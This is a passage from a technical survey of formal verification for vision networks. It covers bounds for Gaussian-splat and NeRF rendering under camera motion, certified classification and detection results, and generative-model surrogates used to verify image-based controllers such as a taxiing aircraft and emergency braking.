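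Subtracting and adding this amount gives a valid lower and upper bound. For example, if x is a single number between 0.8 and 1.2 and the reference is 1, then Δ is 1 − x, and 1 + Δ + Δ² is within 0.2³/0.8 = 0.01 of 1/x. The series converges only if ‖Δ‖ is below 1, so the verifier splits wider ranges first. Li and colleagues used powers up to 8 by default.

For the example matrix, Ji and colleagues combine the gaps between upper and lower bounds for all four entries into one figure. This figure is 1.22 with the usual method, 0.70 with the series, and 0.66 with random samples. The paper prints the lower limit for B as −0.2, which must be a slip for −0.02. With −0.2, the true combined gap would be 0.79, so a bound of 0.70 would be wrong, whereas −0.02 gives exactly 0.66.

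No method of inversion helps much when a blob is long and thin, because S is then close to a matrix with no inverse. In an example from Li and colleagues, the top-left entry of S varies by 1.2%, from 0.3158 to 0.3196, while the bounds on the same entry of the inverse differ by 37%, from 37.9 to 51.9. They retrained the bulldozer scene with a penalty on thin blobs and obtained clearly tighter bounds. Engineers can therefore make a scene easier to verify when they build it, although the certificate then covers the retrained scene, not the original.

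### Which blob hides which

Sorting causes trouble because a verifier that knows only a range for each depth may not know the order. Ji and colleagues replace it with comparisons between pairs. Blob i loses light to blob j only if j is nearer, so the pixel's colour is

Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ ∏ⱼ (1 − aⱼ·Ind(dᵢ − dⱼ))

where Ind is the indicator, 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. No blob needs a place in a sorted list any more.

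In the earlier example, two white blobs have opacities 0.8 and 0.5 and depths x and x + 1. A verifier that sorts the blobs by depth allows any opacity from 0.5 to 0.8 at both positions in the order, which gives the loose bounds 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. With pairwise comparisons, x cancels and the depth difference is always 1, so the first blob is always in front. It keeps all its light, the second keeps 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 of its light, and the total is exactly 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Li and colleagues also tested a scene with three coloured blobs in which each coordinate varies by 0.3. At one pixel, the upper bound on red was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with comparisons, while samples reached 0.574.

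Comparisons help less when the order of the blobs changes. Suppose the first blob's depth ranges from 9 to 11 while the second stays at 10. The pixel's brightness is 0.9 in either order, because both blobs are white. But if the verifier puts separate constant bounds on the two indicators, it gets a range of 0.5 to 1.3, which is wider than the range from sorting. The lower bound comes from letting each blob hide the other, and the upper bound from letting neither hide the other. Splitting the range of depths fixes this in every piece except the one where the order changes.

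If the camera moves without turning, all depths change by the same amount and the Gaussians stay in the same depth order. If it turns, their order can change, which makes the image jump. When two Gaussians adjacent in depth swap, the pixel's colour changes by a₁a₂(c₁ − c₂) times the share of light that the Gaussians in front let through, where a₁ and a₂ are the two Gaussians' opacities at that pixel and c₁ and c₂ are their colours. The jump is small for neighbouring Gaussians of similar colour but can be large where a dark object passes in front of a bright one.

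The pairwise formula also fails when two blobs have exactly the same depth, a case the paper's proof omits. Both indicators are then 0 and neither blob hides the other, so the two white blobs would give 1.3 instead of 0.9. Exact ties should be very rare in a scene learned from photographs, but a scene built by hand could contain them.

### Adding up light along a ray

A NeRF renderer follows a ray from the camera through the pixel. *ProvNeRF* (2024) defines the pixel's colour as an integral along this ray, between a near and a far limit. The version that Ji and colleagues verify uses a sum instead. It divides a ray of length L into N equal parts and evaluates the two networks at the middle of each part. One network returns an opacity value oᵢ, the other returns a colour cᵢ, and the renderer converts the opacity into the share of light that this part of the ray blocks:

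aᵢ = 1 − exp(−oᵢL/N)

The points are at fixed positions along the ray, so the verifier does not have to handle random numbers. The camera's position and angle determine where the points lie in the scene, and ordinary network verification carries the bounds on those locations through the two networks. Linear bounds matter for this step. *Spelunking the Deep* (2022), which computes guaranteed ranges for networks that describe surfaces, rejects plain interval arithmetic as impractical because it misses the cancellation inside each linear layer.

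The last step blends the points in the same way as blobs, but their order along the ray never changes. The usual formula multiplies out the light that each point receives, so the same aᵢ appears in many terms. Ji and colleagues start at the back instead and work forwards:

Vᵢ = aᵢcᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)Vᵢ₊₁

Here Vᵢ is the light that arrives from point i and everything behind it. The final value V₁ is the pixel's colour, which equals the result of the usual formula. The bounds differ because each step brings in only one new opacity.

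Ji and colleagues give an example of five points with brightness 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, from front to back. Their opacities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, and each may be up to 0.1 higher or lower. The usual formula gives bounds of 0.780 and 1.029, the upper of which is brighter than white. The nested formula gives 0.826 and 0.926. The paper compares these bounds with 10,000 random samples, which ranged from 0.831 to 0.922, but the true extremes match the nested bounds up to rounding. Each point passes on a nonnegative share of the light behind it, so one can find the brightest result by starting at the back and choosing the opacity at each point that gives the highest brightness. This gives 0.100, 0.730, 0.849, 0.940 and 0.926 in turn. The darkest result can be found in the same way.

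The bounds are not exact in a real scene because a camera movement changes all the opacities and colours along a ray together. The nested calculation is also slower, since each step needs the result of the one behind it. It works for splats only while their depth order stays fixed, for example when the camera moves without turning.

### What the theorem promises

Ji and colleagues state as Theorem 1 that, with these three replacements, both renderers become *linearly over-approximable*. This means that for any closed and bounded set of scenes and cameras and any tolerance ε above zero, each pixel has piecewise linear lower and upper bounds that differ by less than ε. Li and colleagues give the corresponding soundness theorem for splats in their preprint. They prove it by going through the program line by line and showing that each true value lies within its computed bounds.

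The theorem does not bound the number of linear pieces or the time needed to find them. For a smooth function, shrinking the pieces is enough, but the indicator needs a cut exactly at each jump. When a camera turns in front of a splat scene, the verifier must therefore cut wherever two overlapping blobs swap order. The airplane scene has 51,316 blobs, or about 1.3 billion pairs. Most pairs never overlap in the same pixel, but the verifier would still have to find the ones that do. In the experiments, the verifier divides the range into equal pieces, so some pieces contain a swap.

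Both theorems also assume exact arithmetic, while the program runs on a graphics processor with limited precision. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that it does not claim soundness against rounding errors in the bounding library it uses. A certificate from a splat or NeRF renderer needs the same caveat unless the software also bounds its own rounding errors.

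### How wide the abstract images are

Ji and colleagues measure precision as the distance between each pixel's upper and lower colour bounds, combining red, green and blue. The largest possible distance is √3, or about 1.73, when the bounds run from black to white. For comparison, they rendered 50 random pictures in each piece of the camera range. The table shows the mean distance over all pixels and, in the last column, the largest distance.

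| Scene and camera range | Splats | NeRF | Samples | Largest gap (splats / NeRF / samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer, yaw 0.1 rad | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1.73 / 1.73 / 1.57 |
| Chair, yaw 0.1 rad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.73 / 1.73 / 1.72 |
| Drums, 0.1 m sideways | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.62 / 1.55 / 1.54 |
| Street with trees, 2 m | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.73 / 1.73 / 1.37 |
| Airport, roll 0.03 rad | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 1.70 / 1.68 / 1.41 |
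| Garden, 0.5 m | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 1.59 / 1.53 / 1.21 |
| Airplane, 2 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1.68 / 1.61 / 1.39 |

A largest gap of 1.73 means that the bounds allow at least one pixel to take any colour. In most of these scenes, some pixels also change almost completely across the samples, because an edge passes over them somewhere in the range. The mean gap is a better measure of the method, and for splats it is between 1.2 and 4.5 times the sampled value.

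These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract, in which Ji and colleagues claim "up to 3% over-approximation error" compared with samples, or with their project page, where they put it more strongly as no more than 3%. The mean gap for splats exceeds the sampled one by at least 15%, and by 350% for the street with trees. As a share of the full colour range of 1.73, the excess for splats at the airport is 21%. The 3% figure fits only the best NeRF results, where the mean gaps for the chair, drums and garden exceed the sampled ones by 0.03 or less. It may also refer to the much smaller pieces in the certification experiments. However, Li and colleagues tested the airport with a turn of just 0.001 radians in a single piece and found a mean gap of 0.40, against 0.02 in samples. All these comparisons somewhat overstate the true error, because samples miss the extremes.

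Ji and colleagues attribute the narrower NeRF bounds to the nested formula, which splats cannot use when the camera turns. This is plausible for the bulldozer and the chair, but NeRF also has narrower bounds in the rows where the camera moves without turning. Part of the difference may come from the reconstructed scenes, because NeRF scores lower on a standard measure of picture quality in seven of the nine, and a blurrier picture changes less as the camera moves. For at least the bulldozer and the street, the table also compares NeRF bounds with samples from a splat scene, since the sampled figures are identical to those for splats in the preprint.

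### Certifying a classifier around a full circle

In the most ambitious experiment, the camera circles an object once at a fixed distance and height. Ji and colleagues divided the circle into equal pieces, computed an abstract image for each, and used CROWN to check whether a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classifies every image that the abstract image contains. The last two columns show the share of pieces that CROWN certified and the share in which the classifier made no errors on sampled images. The second share is an upper limit on what any sound method could certify.

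| Object and scene model | Distance | Pieces | Time | Certified | Correct in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 40 m | 62,832 | 19 h | 74.5% | 96.0% |
| Car, splats | 8 m | 62,832 | 15 h | 76.7% | 96.3% |
| Truck, splats | 4 m | 62,832 | 16 h | 31.9% | 71.8% |
| Airplane, NeRF | 40 m | 3,142 | 1.6 h | 22.8% | 25.6% |
| Car, NeRF | 4 m | 3,142 | 2 h | 42.1% | 75.9% |

For the airplane in the splat scene, the proofs cover about 268 of 360 degrees. Sampling found errors in 4% of the pieces, and the remaining 21.5% are undecided. For the truck, the undecided share is larger than the certified one. The certified share for the airplane in the NeRF scene is low because the classifier is usually wrong there, with the camera 36 metres above the aircraft instead of 10. CROWN certified almost every piece in which the samples were correct.

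Each piece in the splat scenes covers 0.0001 radians, or 4 millimetres of camera travel at a distance of 40 metres. If the aircraft is 30 metres long and fills most of an 80-pixel picture, its nose and tail move by about three-thousandths of a pixel within a piece. A movement this small rarely changes a classifier's output, so loose bounds probably explain most of the undecided pieces. The NeRF runs took much less time mainly because their pieces are 20 times as wide. A single piece took longer in the NeRF airplane scene (1.8 seconds) than in the splat version (1.1 seconds).

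Ji and colleagues claim to be the first to prove tight guarantees for ordinary vision networks, from scene to output, as a camera makes a full circle around an object. They analyze the whole circle but certify only part of it. The certificates also apply only to a camera exactly on the circle, at a fixed distance and height. Allowing the height to vary by 5 centimetres up or down, in steps of 4 millimetres, would multiply the number of pieces by 25. At the same speed per piece, analyzing the airplane would take almost three weeks.

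### Position estimates and object detection

In two further experiments, the camera moves along a straight line. The first uses GateNet, a network that estimates an object's relative position. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned it on pictures of the airplane and truck, and they count a piece as certified if the error stays within 20% of the true value. The second uses a YOLO-based detector, which draws boxes around objects and has a small backbone from the verification competition. In this experiment, a piece is certified if the detector always produces a box with a confidence above a chosen threshold.

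| Object and scene model | Position: certified / correct in samples | Range | Detection: certified / correct in samples | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 23.3% / 52.4% | 6 m | 51.4% / 81.5% | 6 m |
| Truck, splats | 22.2% / 37.6% | 1 m | 42.4% / 47.2% | 1 m |
| Airplane, NeRF | 37.2% / 46.7% | 20 m | 80.4% / 92.2% | 3.5 m |
| Truck, NeRF | 70.0% / 75.1% | 2 m | 71.0% / 100% | 1.5 m |

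For the truck in the NeRF scene, CROWN certified nearly every piece in which the position estimates met the tolerance. The weaker results are partly due to weak networks, since even on samples GateNet met the tolerance in only about half of the airplane pieces. The tolerance was not strict. If the 20% refers to distance from the camera, it allows an error of about 35 metres for the airplane in the splat scene, which is 174 metres away.

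A confident box satisfies the detection property as stated even if it surrounds the wrong part of the picture. For a car or an aircraft, a useful property would also require the box to overlap the object's true position, which the scene model can supply. The thresholds were 0.45 and 0.46 for the splat scenes but only 0.12 for the NeRF scenes, so the higher percentages for NeRF do not show that NeRF scenes are easier to verify.

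### Changing the objects and their colours

The same calculation works if the camera stays still and the scene changes, because the blobs' positions, colours and opacities are inputs to the renderer. Li and colleagues took two roadside trees in the street scene and varied their red channel by up to 0.5, their position by 1 metre, and their opacity by 0.1. The bounds contained all the sampled images but were looser for opacity, which enters many products in the blending step. For NeRF, Ji and colleagues varied the hue or saturation of all points at once. Changing the bulldozer's hue by 0.15 gave a mean gap of 0.17, close to the 0.14 found by sampling. Changing the trees' opacity by 0.2 gave a mean gap of 0.59, more than twice the 0.27 found by sampling.

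These experiments compute the abstract image but do not use it to verify a network. Ji and colleagues report certifying networks only against camera movements, so we don't yet know how many scene changes the bounds are tight enough to certify networks against.

Lighting is harder to handle because each blob stores only the colour it had in the photographs, including any shadow or sunlight that fell on it. If a tree moves by a metre, its shadow stays where it was, because the shadow is part of the colour of the blobs on the ground. The NeRF in this method also stores light and surface colour together. As with a single photograph, changing the hue of the whole scene can represent a tinted light, but not a change in the sun's position or a moving shadow. Verifying moving shadows would require a scene model that separates surfaces from light, and bounds for the steps that combine them.

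### Speed, memory and precision

The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of blobs, so a pixel that 10,000 blobs might affect requires 100 million comparisons. Li and colleagues therefore divide the picture into small tiles and process the blobs in batches. For a 48 × 48 picture of the street, increasing the tiles from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 pixels reduced the time from 283 to 110 seconds but increased the memory from about 2 to 15 gigabytes. The largest scene listed in the preprint has 878,217 blobs. The largest in the NeurIPS paper has 617,371, fewer than the "up to 1M" in its abstract.

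Li and colleagues also compared their method with the interval images of Habeeb and colleagues. They converted triangle scenes to splats and moved the camera without turning it, since interval images don't permit turns. When the camera could move 1 centimetre in any direction in a city scene, their method took 105 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for interval images. In the street scene, their method was less than twice as fast. The preprint's claim that the method preserves precision holds only for the smallest movements. At 1 centimetre, the mean gap in the street scene was 0.07, against 0.05 for interval images. At 2 centimetres it rose to 0.24, while the gap for interval images stayed at 0.05.

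The largest gap shows the opposite pattern. In the street scene at 1 centimetre, it is 0.74 for splats and 1.25 for interval images, probably because the blobs have soft edges. A pixel changes colour at once when a triangle's edge crosses its centre, but gradually as a blob's edge passes over it.

### Six camera parameters and separate pixels

Precision drops sharply when the camera can both move and turn in all directions. In a city scene rendered at 48 × 48 pixels, Li and colleagues let all three coordinates vary by 1 centimetre and all three angles by 0.001 radians. Without splitting, the mean gap was 0.69, compared with 0.04 in samples. Doubling the ranges raised it to 1.19, out of a possible 1.73, compared with 0.07 in samples. Few networks could pass a check on an image that uncertain. Splitting would help, but the number of pieces multiplies with each of the six dimensions split.

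Using the existing bounds better might reduce the need for splitting. Until the last step, the verifier represents each pixel as a linear function of the camera's position, the form used to solve the two-pixel example. Ji and colleagues then bound each pixel's colour independently, which discards this dependence on position. Li and colleagues had already suggested representing the correlations between pixels symbolically as future work. Keeping the linear functions while the bounds pass through the network would be a natural next step, although it takes more memory.

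Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method also takes longer than sampling and assumes that the reconstructed scene matches reality. *QuantileGS* (2026), which cites their paper, addresses this assumption with statistical bounds on the colour errors of splat renderings. In their conference slides, Ji and colleagues also describe the pipeline as *open loop*, meaning that the network's output does not affect where the camera goes next. To prove that a drone lands safely, a verifier would have to feed each output back into the drone's movement and render the next set of views, as AirVerif does for triangles. Any looseness in one abstract image would then widen the range of camera positions for the next.

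## Replacing the renderer with a learned image generator

A reconstructed scene shows one place as it looked when someone photographed it. If a proof should also cover variation that no scene model describes, such as worn paint or a different stretch of road, engineers can train a neural network to draw the pictures. This surrogate generator G takes the scene parameters s and a few extra numbers z, the *latent variables*, and returns an image. The scene parameters contain what the property refers to, such as the vehicle's position, and the latent variables account for the remaining differences between the training images. With G in place of the renderer, the statement to prove is

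for all s in S and z in Z, Φ(s, p(G(s, z)))

where Z is a range of latent values, usually a box. Because both G and p are neural networks, a standard verifier can process the joined network without special bounds for perspective, sorting or hidden surfaces. In exchange, the guarantee depends on how well G imitates the camera.

### A taxiing aircraft

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to a small aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its right wing. They wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it settles near the centre line. The two scene parameters are the aircraft's sideways offset from the centre line and its heading error, the angle between its direction and the runway's. The network under test estimates both from the image, and a fixed formula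 turns the estimates into a steering angle.

For training data, Katz and colleagues took 10,000 images in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with offsets of up to 11 metres and heading errors of up to 30 degrees on either side. They cropped each image, converted it to greyscale and reduced it to 8 × 16 pixels, the controller's input format. The joined network has four inputs (two scene parameters and two latent variables), compared with 128 for the controller alone.

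The generator, G, is one half of a *conditional generative adversarial network*, or conditional GAN. It takes a state and random latent variables and produces an image. A second network, the discriminator, takes real and generated images with their states and estimates which images are real. The two networks are trained against each other until the generated images resemble real ones for the same state. The latent variables were meant to capture the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

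Katz and colleagues first trained a generator with convolutional layers, which most verifiers of the time could not handle. They then trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to copy that generator's images. When they trained the small network directly as a GAN instead, it seemed to draw only the gaps between the dashes. This failure, called *mode collapse*, is particularly harmful in verification because a proof based on that network would not have covered any image with a dash in view.

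For the proof, Katz and colleagues divided the range of states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network could produce for any state in the cell and any latent values. A model of the aircraft's motion turned these limits into a rectangle of possible next states, and every cell overlapping the rectangle counted as reachable from the original cell. Because the number of cells is finite, tracing which cells can be reached from which can determine what happens over an unlimited time.

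If the aircraft starts anywhere on the 20-metre-wide runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small area near the centre line. The set stops changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays in that area from then on. The aircraft also stays on the runway from any offset as long as its heading error is reasonably small. In the unproved cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, probably with too little room to turn.

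### Measuring what the generator leaves out

All of this holds for generated images. To find out how well they represent the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues calculated how close the generator can come to each training image. For an image oᵢ taken in state sᵢ, this distance is

dᵢ = min over z in Z of ‖oᵢ − G(sᵢ, z)‖

The *recall* at a distance r is the share of training images for which dᵢ is at most r. Random sampling of z could miss the closest match, so Katz and colleagues used a verification tool to find the minimum distance. As expected, the network that copied the convolutional generator came closer to the training images than the one with mode collapse.

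The distance is Euclidean, so a value of 1 can mean that one pixel changes from black to white. It can also mean that 128 pixels each change by 0.09, almost three times the competition's large pixel-ball radius of 8/255. An image can therefore be close by this measure and still lie well outside the range of noise that a verifier usually considers. The measure also weights every pixel equally, whereas the controller may depend heavily on a few of them. In the chosen generator's worst match, the runway's edge line is at a slightly wrong angle, which could change the steering.

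Recall measures only whether the generator can produce the images in the dataset. It does not cover other runways or weather, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work, and it does not penalise a generator for producing impossible images. Their generator often produced distorted images of this kind near the edges of the latent range, so they narrowed both latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 before the proof. This removed 36% of the latent square but hardly affected recall.

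### The distance to a lane marker

A year earlier, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) had tested perception alone, without following the vehicle through time, in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*. Their network estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They trained a generator on 10,000 black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels from the driving simulator AirSim. The generator's only inputs are the distance and the car's angle. Since these inputs determine the image, the team could train it to reproduce each image without a discriminator.

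The property requires the estimate to be within 25 centimetres of the true distance. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and checked each with the solver dReal, which also handles smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. dReal proved the property in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no answer in 126. The run took 208 hours, with up to five cells checked at a time. Each counterexample consists of a distance and an angle, so engineers can see where the network fails and collect more training images there.

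The generator can also draw an image that doesn't match the stated distance. Suppose it draws the lane marker as it would look from 20 centimetres further away. Even if the network's estimate is proved to be within 25 centimetres of the stated distance, it could be off by up to 45 centimetres on the corresponding real image. Serrano and colleagues also trained the generator and the perception network on the same images, so the training of both may have missed the same situations.

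A second experiment added breaks of varying width to the lane marker and represented them with a latent variable, z. The network that learned z had to be restricted, because otherwise changing z also altered the part of the picture that depends on distance and angle. With a looser tolerance of 50 centimetres, dReal verified 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

### Keeping the state and the steering together

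The cell method for the taxiing aircraft marks many unreachable states as reachable, partly because it bounds the steering separately from the state. Suppose the offset y lies between −1 and 1 metre and the controller always corrects half of it. The next offset is y − y/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the verifier stores only that the offset lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, it calculates a next offset between −1.5 and 1.5, a wider range than it started with.

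Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid this by adding the motion model to the joined network, so the verifier bounds the next state directly. They first tried this with α,β-CROWN, but the aircraft's motion depends on the tangent of the steering angle, and the loose initial bounds on that angle included 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They switched to nnenum, a tool that computes the exact outputs of a ReLU network and keeps their linear dependence on the inputs. A linear approximation of the motion, widened by its largest possible error, then gives the next states.

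The method also loses precision each time it rounds the result outwards to whole cells. Cai and colleagues therefore *unroll* the control loop, chaining the generator, controller and motion model two or three times and rounding only at the end. For the aircraft, each extra step adds two latent variables because the camera takes a new picture.

Starting from one cell, the older method marks 55 cells as reachable after two steps. Including the motion model reduces this to 40, and unrolling two steps reduces it to 25. Once the reachable set stops changing, the counts are 661, 383 and 240. The unrolled method's final set is therefore 64% smaller than the older method's. Cai and colleagues report a 175% reduction in their conclusion, but that is how much larger the older method's set is. When they doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method was still precise enough to prove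 that the aircraft stays on the runway.

The improvement takes much more computation. Computing the links for all cells took 51 machine hours with one step and 3,955 machine hours (165 days on a single machine) with two.

### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also tested a car that has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance, up to 60 metres, and the speed, up to 30 metres per second. They divided the state space into 100 × 100 cells. They tested a convolutional controller on greyscale images and a controller with transformer layers on colour images, all 32 × 32 pixels. They first used simulations to identify cells from which the car can crash. The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells the verifier then proved safe.

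| Controller | Images per second | Unsafe in simulation | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 images per second, but the main text supports the order given here. The printed braking formula must also be missing a scale factor, because without one the car could stop within 60 metres only from speeds below about 1.3 metres per second, which is inconsistent with thousands of safe cells.

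The zero in the first row comes from rounding. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 0.3 metres per second, or 1.5 centimetres between two images, but each cell is 60 centimetres long. A car at the near end of its cell can cross into the next one, and the method then assumes it may be anywhere in that cell. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the reachable cells extend from the far end of the range to a collision, although the real car would have rolled at most 1.5 metres.

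Cai and colleagues conclude that the older method proves no state safe in this system, because their more precise one-step method failed. In their abstract, they link the failure to images with 24 times as many values as the aircraft images. But that figure applies to the colour images of the transformer version, for which even the one-step method proved 390 cells safe. The short interval between images explains the failure better than their size does.

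### A controller that never pauses

Taking images more often usually improves control, but in these experiments it made the proof harder. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found the same conflict for the taxiing aircraft. With a version of the cell method, they could verify 90% of the state space at one image per second, 76% at ten and none at 100.

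The proposed method treats the controller as if it reacted continuously. For each cell, it simulates the aircraft for a short time, encloses the simulated states in a slightly larger region and fits a linear formula to the steering commands there. It then widens the formula into a band that should contain every command the joined network can give in the region. Existing tools for differential equations can follow the aircraft's motion under such a band without dividing the motion into control steps. If the calculated motion leaves the region, the method enlarges the region and starts again.

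With this method, 84% of the state space appeared safe. This is not yet a proof, because it assumes that the bands contain all commands. α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute this assumption for about 80% of the cells, even with up to 12 hours for α,β-CROWN. They confirmed most of the remaining bands but found a few that were about 5% too narrow. Widening all bands by 10% lowered the apparently safe share to 83% and left about as many cells unconfirmed.

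ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues planned to submit these checks to the verification competition. The competition's taxiing benchmark probably comes from this work, but it has only 60 instances, while each of the 16,384 cells would need a confirmed band.

### Learning the change itself

The generators so far draw a scene from its parameters. Other researchers start from a photograph, as in the methods that use a formula, and train a generator to change it. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, define the set of changed versions of a photograph x as

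{G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the average and spread of the model's distribution over latent values for x, and δ limits the size of the change. A classifier satisfies the property if it classifies every image in this set correctly.

Many image generators use the sigmoid function in the last layer to keep brightness between 0 and 1, so generating a 32 × 32 colour image requires 3,072 sigmoids. A sigmoid is curved, so a verifier can't split it into straight pieces as it can a ReLU. Very fine piecewise bounds on all 3,072 would make the problem too large. Wu and colleagues start with one straight upper and lower bound for each sigmoid and tighten them only where a false counterexample shows they are too loose.

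Suppose a sigmoid's input x lies between −4 and 4. A straight upper bound that meets the curve at −4 and touches it again near 1.5 allows a brightness of 0.60 at x = 0, where the true value is 0.50. A counterexample with a brightness of 0.58 at that point would be false, because the generator cannot produce it. The refinement adds an upper bound with two pieces, 0.5 + 0.12x to the left of zero and 0.5 + 0.25x to the right. This bound never falls below the curve, and it equals 0.50 at x = 0, which excludes the false counterexample. The verifier then runs again, with at most 30 new bounds in the first round and twice as many in each later one.

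For fog on CIFAR-10 photographs, this raised the average certified δ for one pair of networks slightly, from 0.273 with ordinary branching to 0.287, while the average time rose from 34 to 141 seconds. Bound propagation without branching reached 0.219. The type of change had a much larger effect. With δ = 0.2, the method certified 96 of 100 MNIST digits for brightness but only 4 for shear. Wu and colleagues call these changes real-world distribution shifts, but they produced them with image-processing code. A formula would describe brightness and shear directly, so a learned generator has a clearer advantage for fog.

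GCert, which Yuan and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2023, treats a change such as a weather effect, a new visual style or the closing of a person's eyes as a direction in a generator's latent space. Moving along one direction gives a line segment, which is a much smaller input set than a box and makes complete verification practical. The method only works if moving along the direction changes the image continuously and doesn't alter other features.

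### Skipping the image

A detailed generator can be harder to verify than the classifier it feeds. Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (CVPR 2023), leave the generator out of the proof. They split the classifier into early layers that turn an image into a list of features and final layers that turn the features into a class. After the early layers, they attach an *encoding head*, an invertible network that maps the features to latent values. A decoder learns to turn these values back into images.

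To verify a set of latent values, the method applies the inverse of the encoding head to get features, then passes them through the final layers. The verifier does not process the decoder or the early layers. Hanspal and Lomuscio use three types of latent set. A segment connects the codes of two photographs, such as two views of an object. An axis varies one latent value that training has tied to a particular attribute. A region allows small changes in all the latent values.

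In one test on a gender classifier, each segment represented a flip of the head in a portrait. The table shows results on 100 segments for the paper's method and for verification through a decoder.

| What the verifier processes | Proved | Undecided | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and whole classifier | 61 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and whole classifier | 64 | 7 | 22.3 s |
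| Large residual decoder and whole classifier | 0 | 58 | – |
| Inverted head and final layers, four versions | 88–99 | 0 | 0.4–2.7 s |

The method also produced proofs for a residual network that recognises traffic signs, covering 94 of 100 segments in one version and 96 in the other. For regions, however, it certified fewer than 10% of cases, even when each latent value could change by only 0.01.

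Each version has its own latent space, so a segment between two portraits passes through different intermediate faces in each. The higher success rate in the table therefore does not mean that the new method gives stronger proofs for the same images. Attacks also caused many more errors on the decoders' images, perhaps because these were blurrier than the classifier was used to.

Using the classifier's own early layers to help define the set adds a further risk. Suppose a network recognises a sign from the front and at 20 degrees but misreads it at 10 degrees because its early layers produce unusual features there. If those features lie off the segment between the two end views, the proof can succeed without covering the mistake. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that they do not solve the problem of incomplete latent sets, but they measure how far real intermediate views lie from the segment,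 which can reveal views that the set misses.

Counterexamples found in the latent space also need to be checked on the decoded images. Only 34% of those for portraits were still misclassified after decoding, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short search near each false counterexample found a genuine one in every portrait case and raised the share for traffic signs to 92%.

### What a box of latent values covers

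If the generator cannot produce some possible images, a proof can succeed without covering them. This is worse than producing impossible images, which only make the proof harder. A generator that produces too wide a range of images is therefore safer, but training favors images that resemble the dataset, and engineers often narrow the latent range to remove bad images or make verification feasible.

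The table lists estimates of how much of each generator's latent distribution the verified range contains. The estimate for the lane marker assumes the usual standard normal distribution.

| System | Latent variables | Verified range of each | Share of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 2 | ±0.8 | 64% |
| Lane marker with breaks | 1 | ±0.1 | 8% |
| Emergency braking | 4 | ±0.01 | about 1 in 250 million |

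The braking proofs therefore cover hardly any variation in how the road or the vehicle ahead looks. For each distance, the generator probably produces almost the same image throughout the verified range. The larger images and the transformer layers show that verifiers can handle more complex networks, but they do not extend the certificate to more kinds of weather or models of car.

A latent range has no unit such as metres or degrees, so certificates from different generators are hard to compare. In the fog experiment, Wu and colleagues certified the same classifier up to an average δ of 0.287 with one generator and 0.194 with another. Either the same δ stands for different amounts of fog or one generator is harder to verify, and δ alone is not enough to tell which. Because σ(x) scales the change, the same δ can also stand for different amounts of change in different photographs.

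Wu and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that a well-trained generator comes close to most real changed images with high probability. They caution that the assumptions behind this result may not hold in practice and recommend inspecting both the learned changes and the counterexamples. The classifier needs work if a counterexample looks realistic, and otherwise the generator does. Inspection cannot reveal a type of image that the generator never produces, so engineers also need to compare the generated images with new photographs. They can then add an error margin around the generated images.

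### Diffusion models and video

Better generators would produce more realistic pictures, but they are difficult to verify. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and gradually removes it, running a large network at each step. If it works directly on a 32 × 32 colour image, the noise is 3,072 numbers, so the joined network has as many uncertain inputs as the pixel problem it was meant to replace. The verifier must also carry its bounds through the large network many times, and the errors accumulate as they do over several control steps. Cai and colleagues found it impractical to unroll more than three steps, even with much smaller networks.

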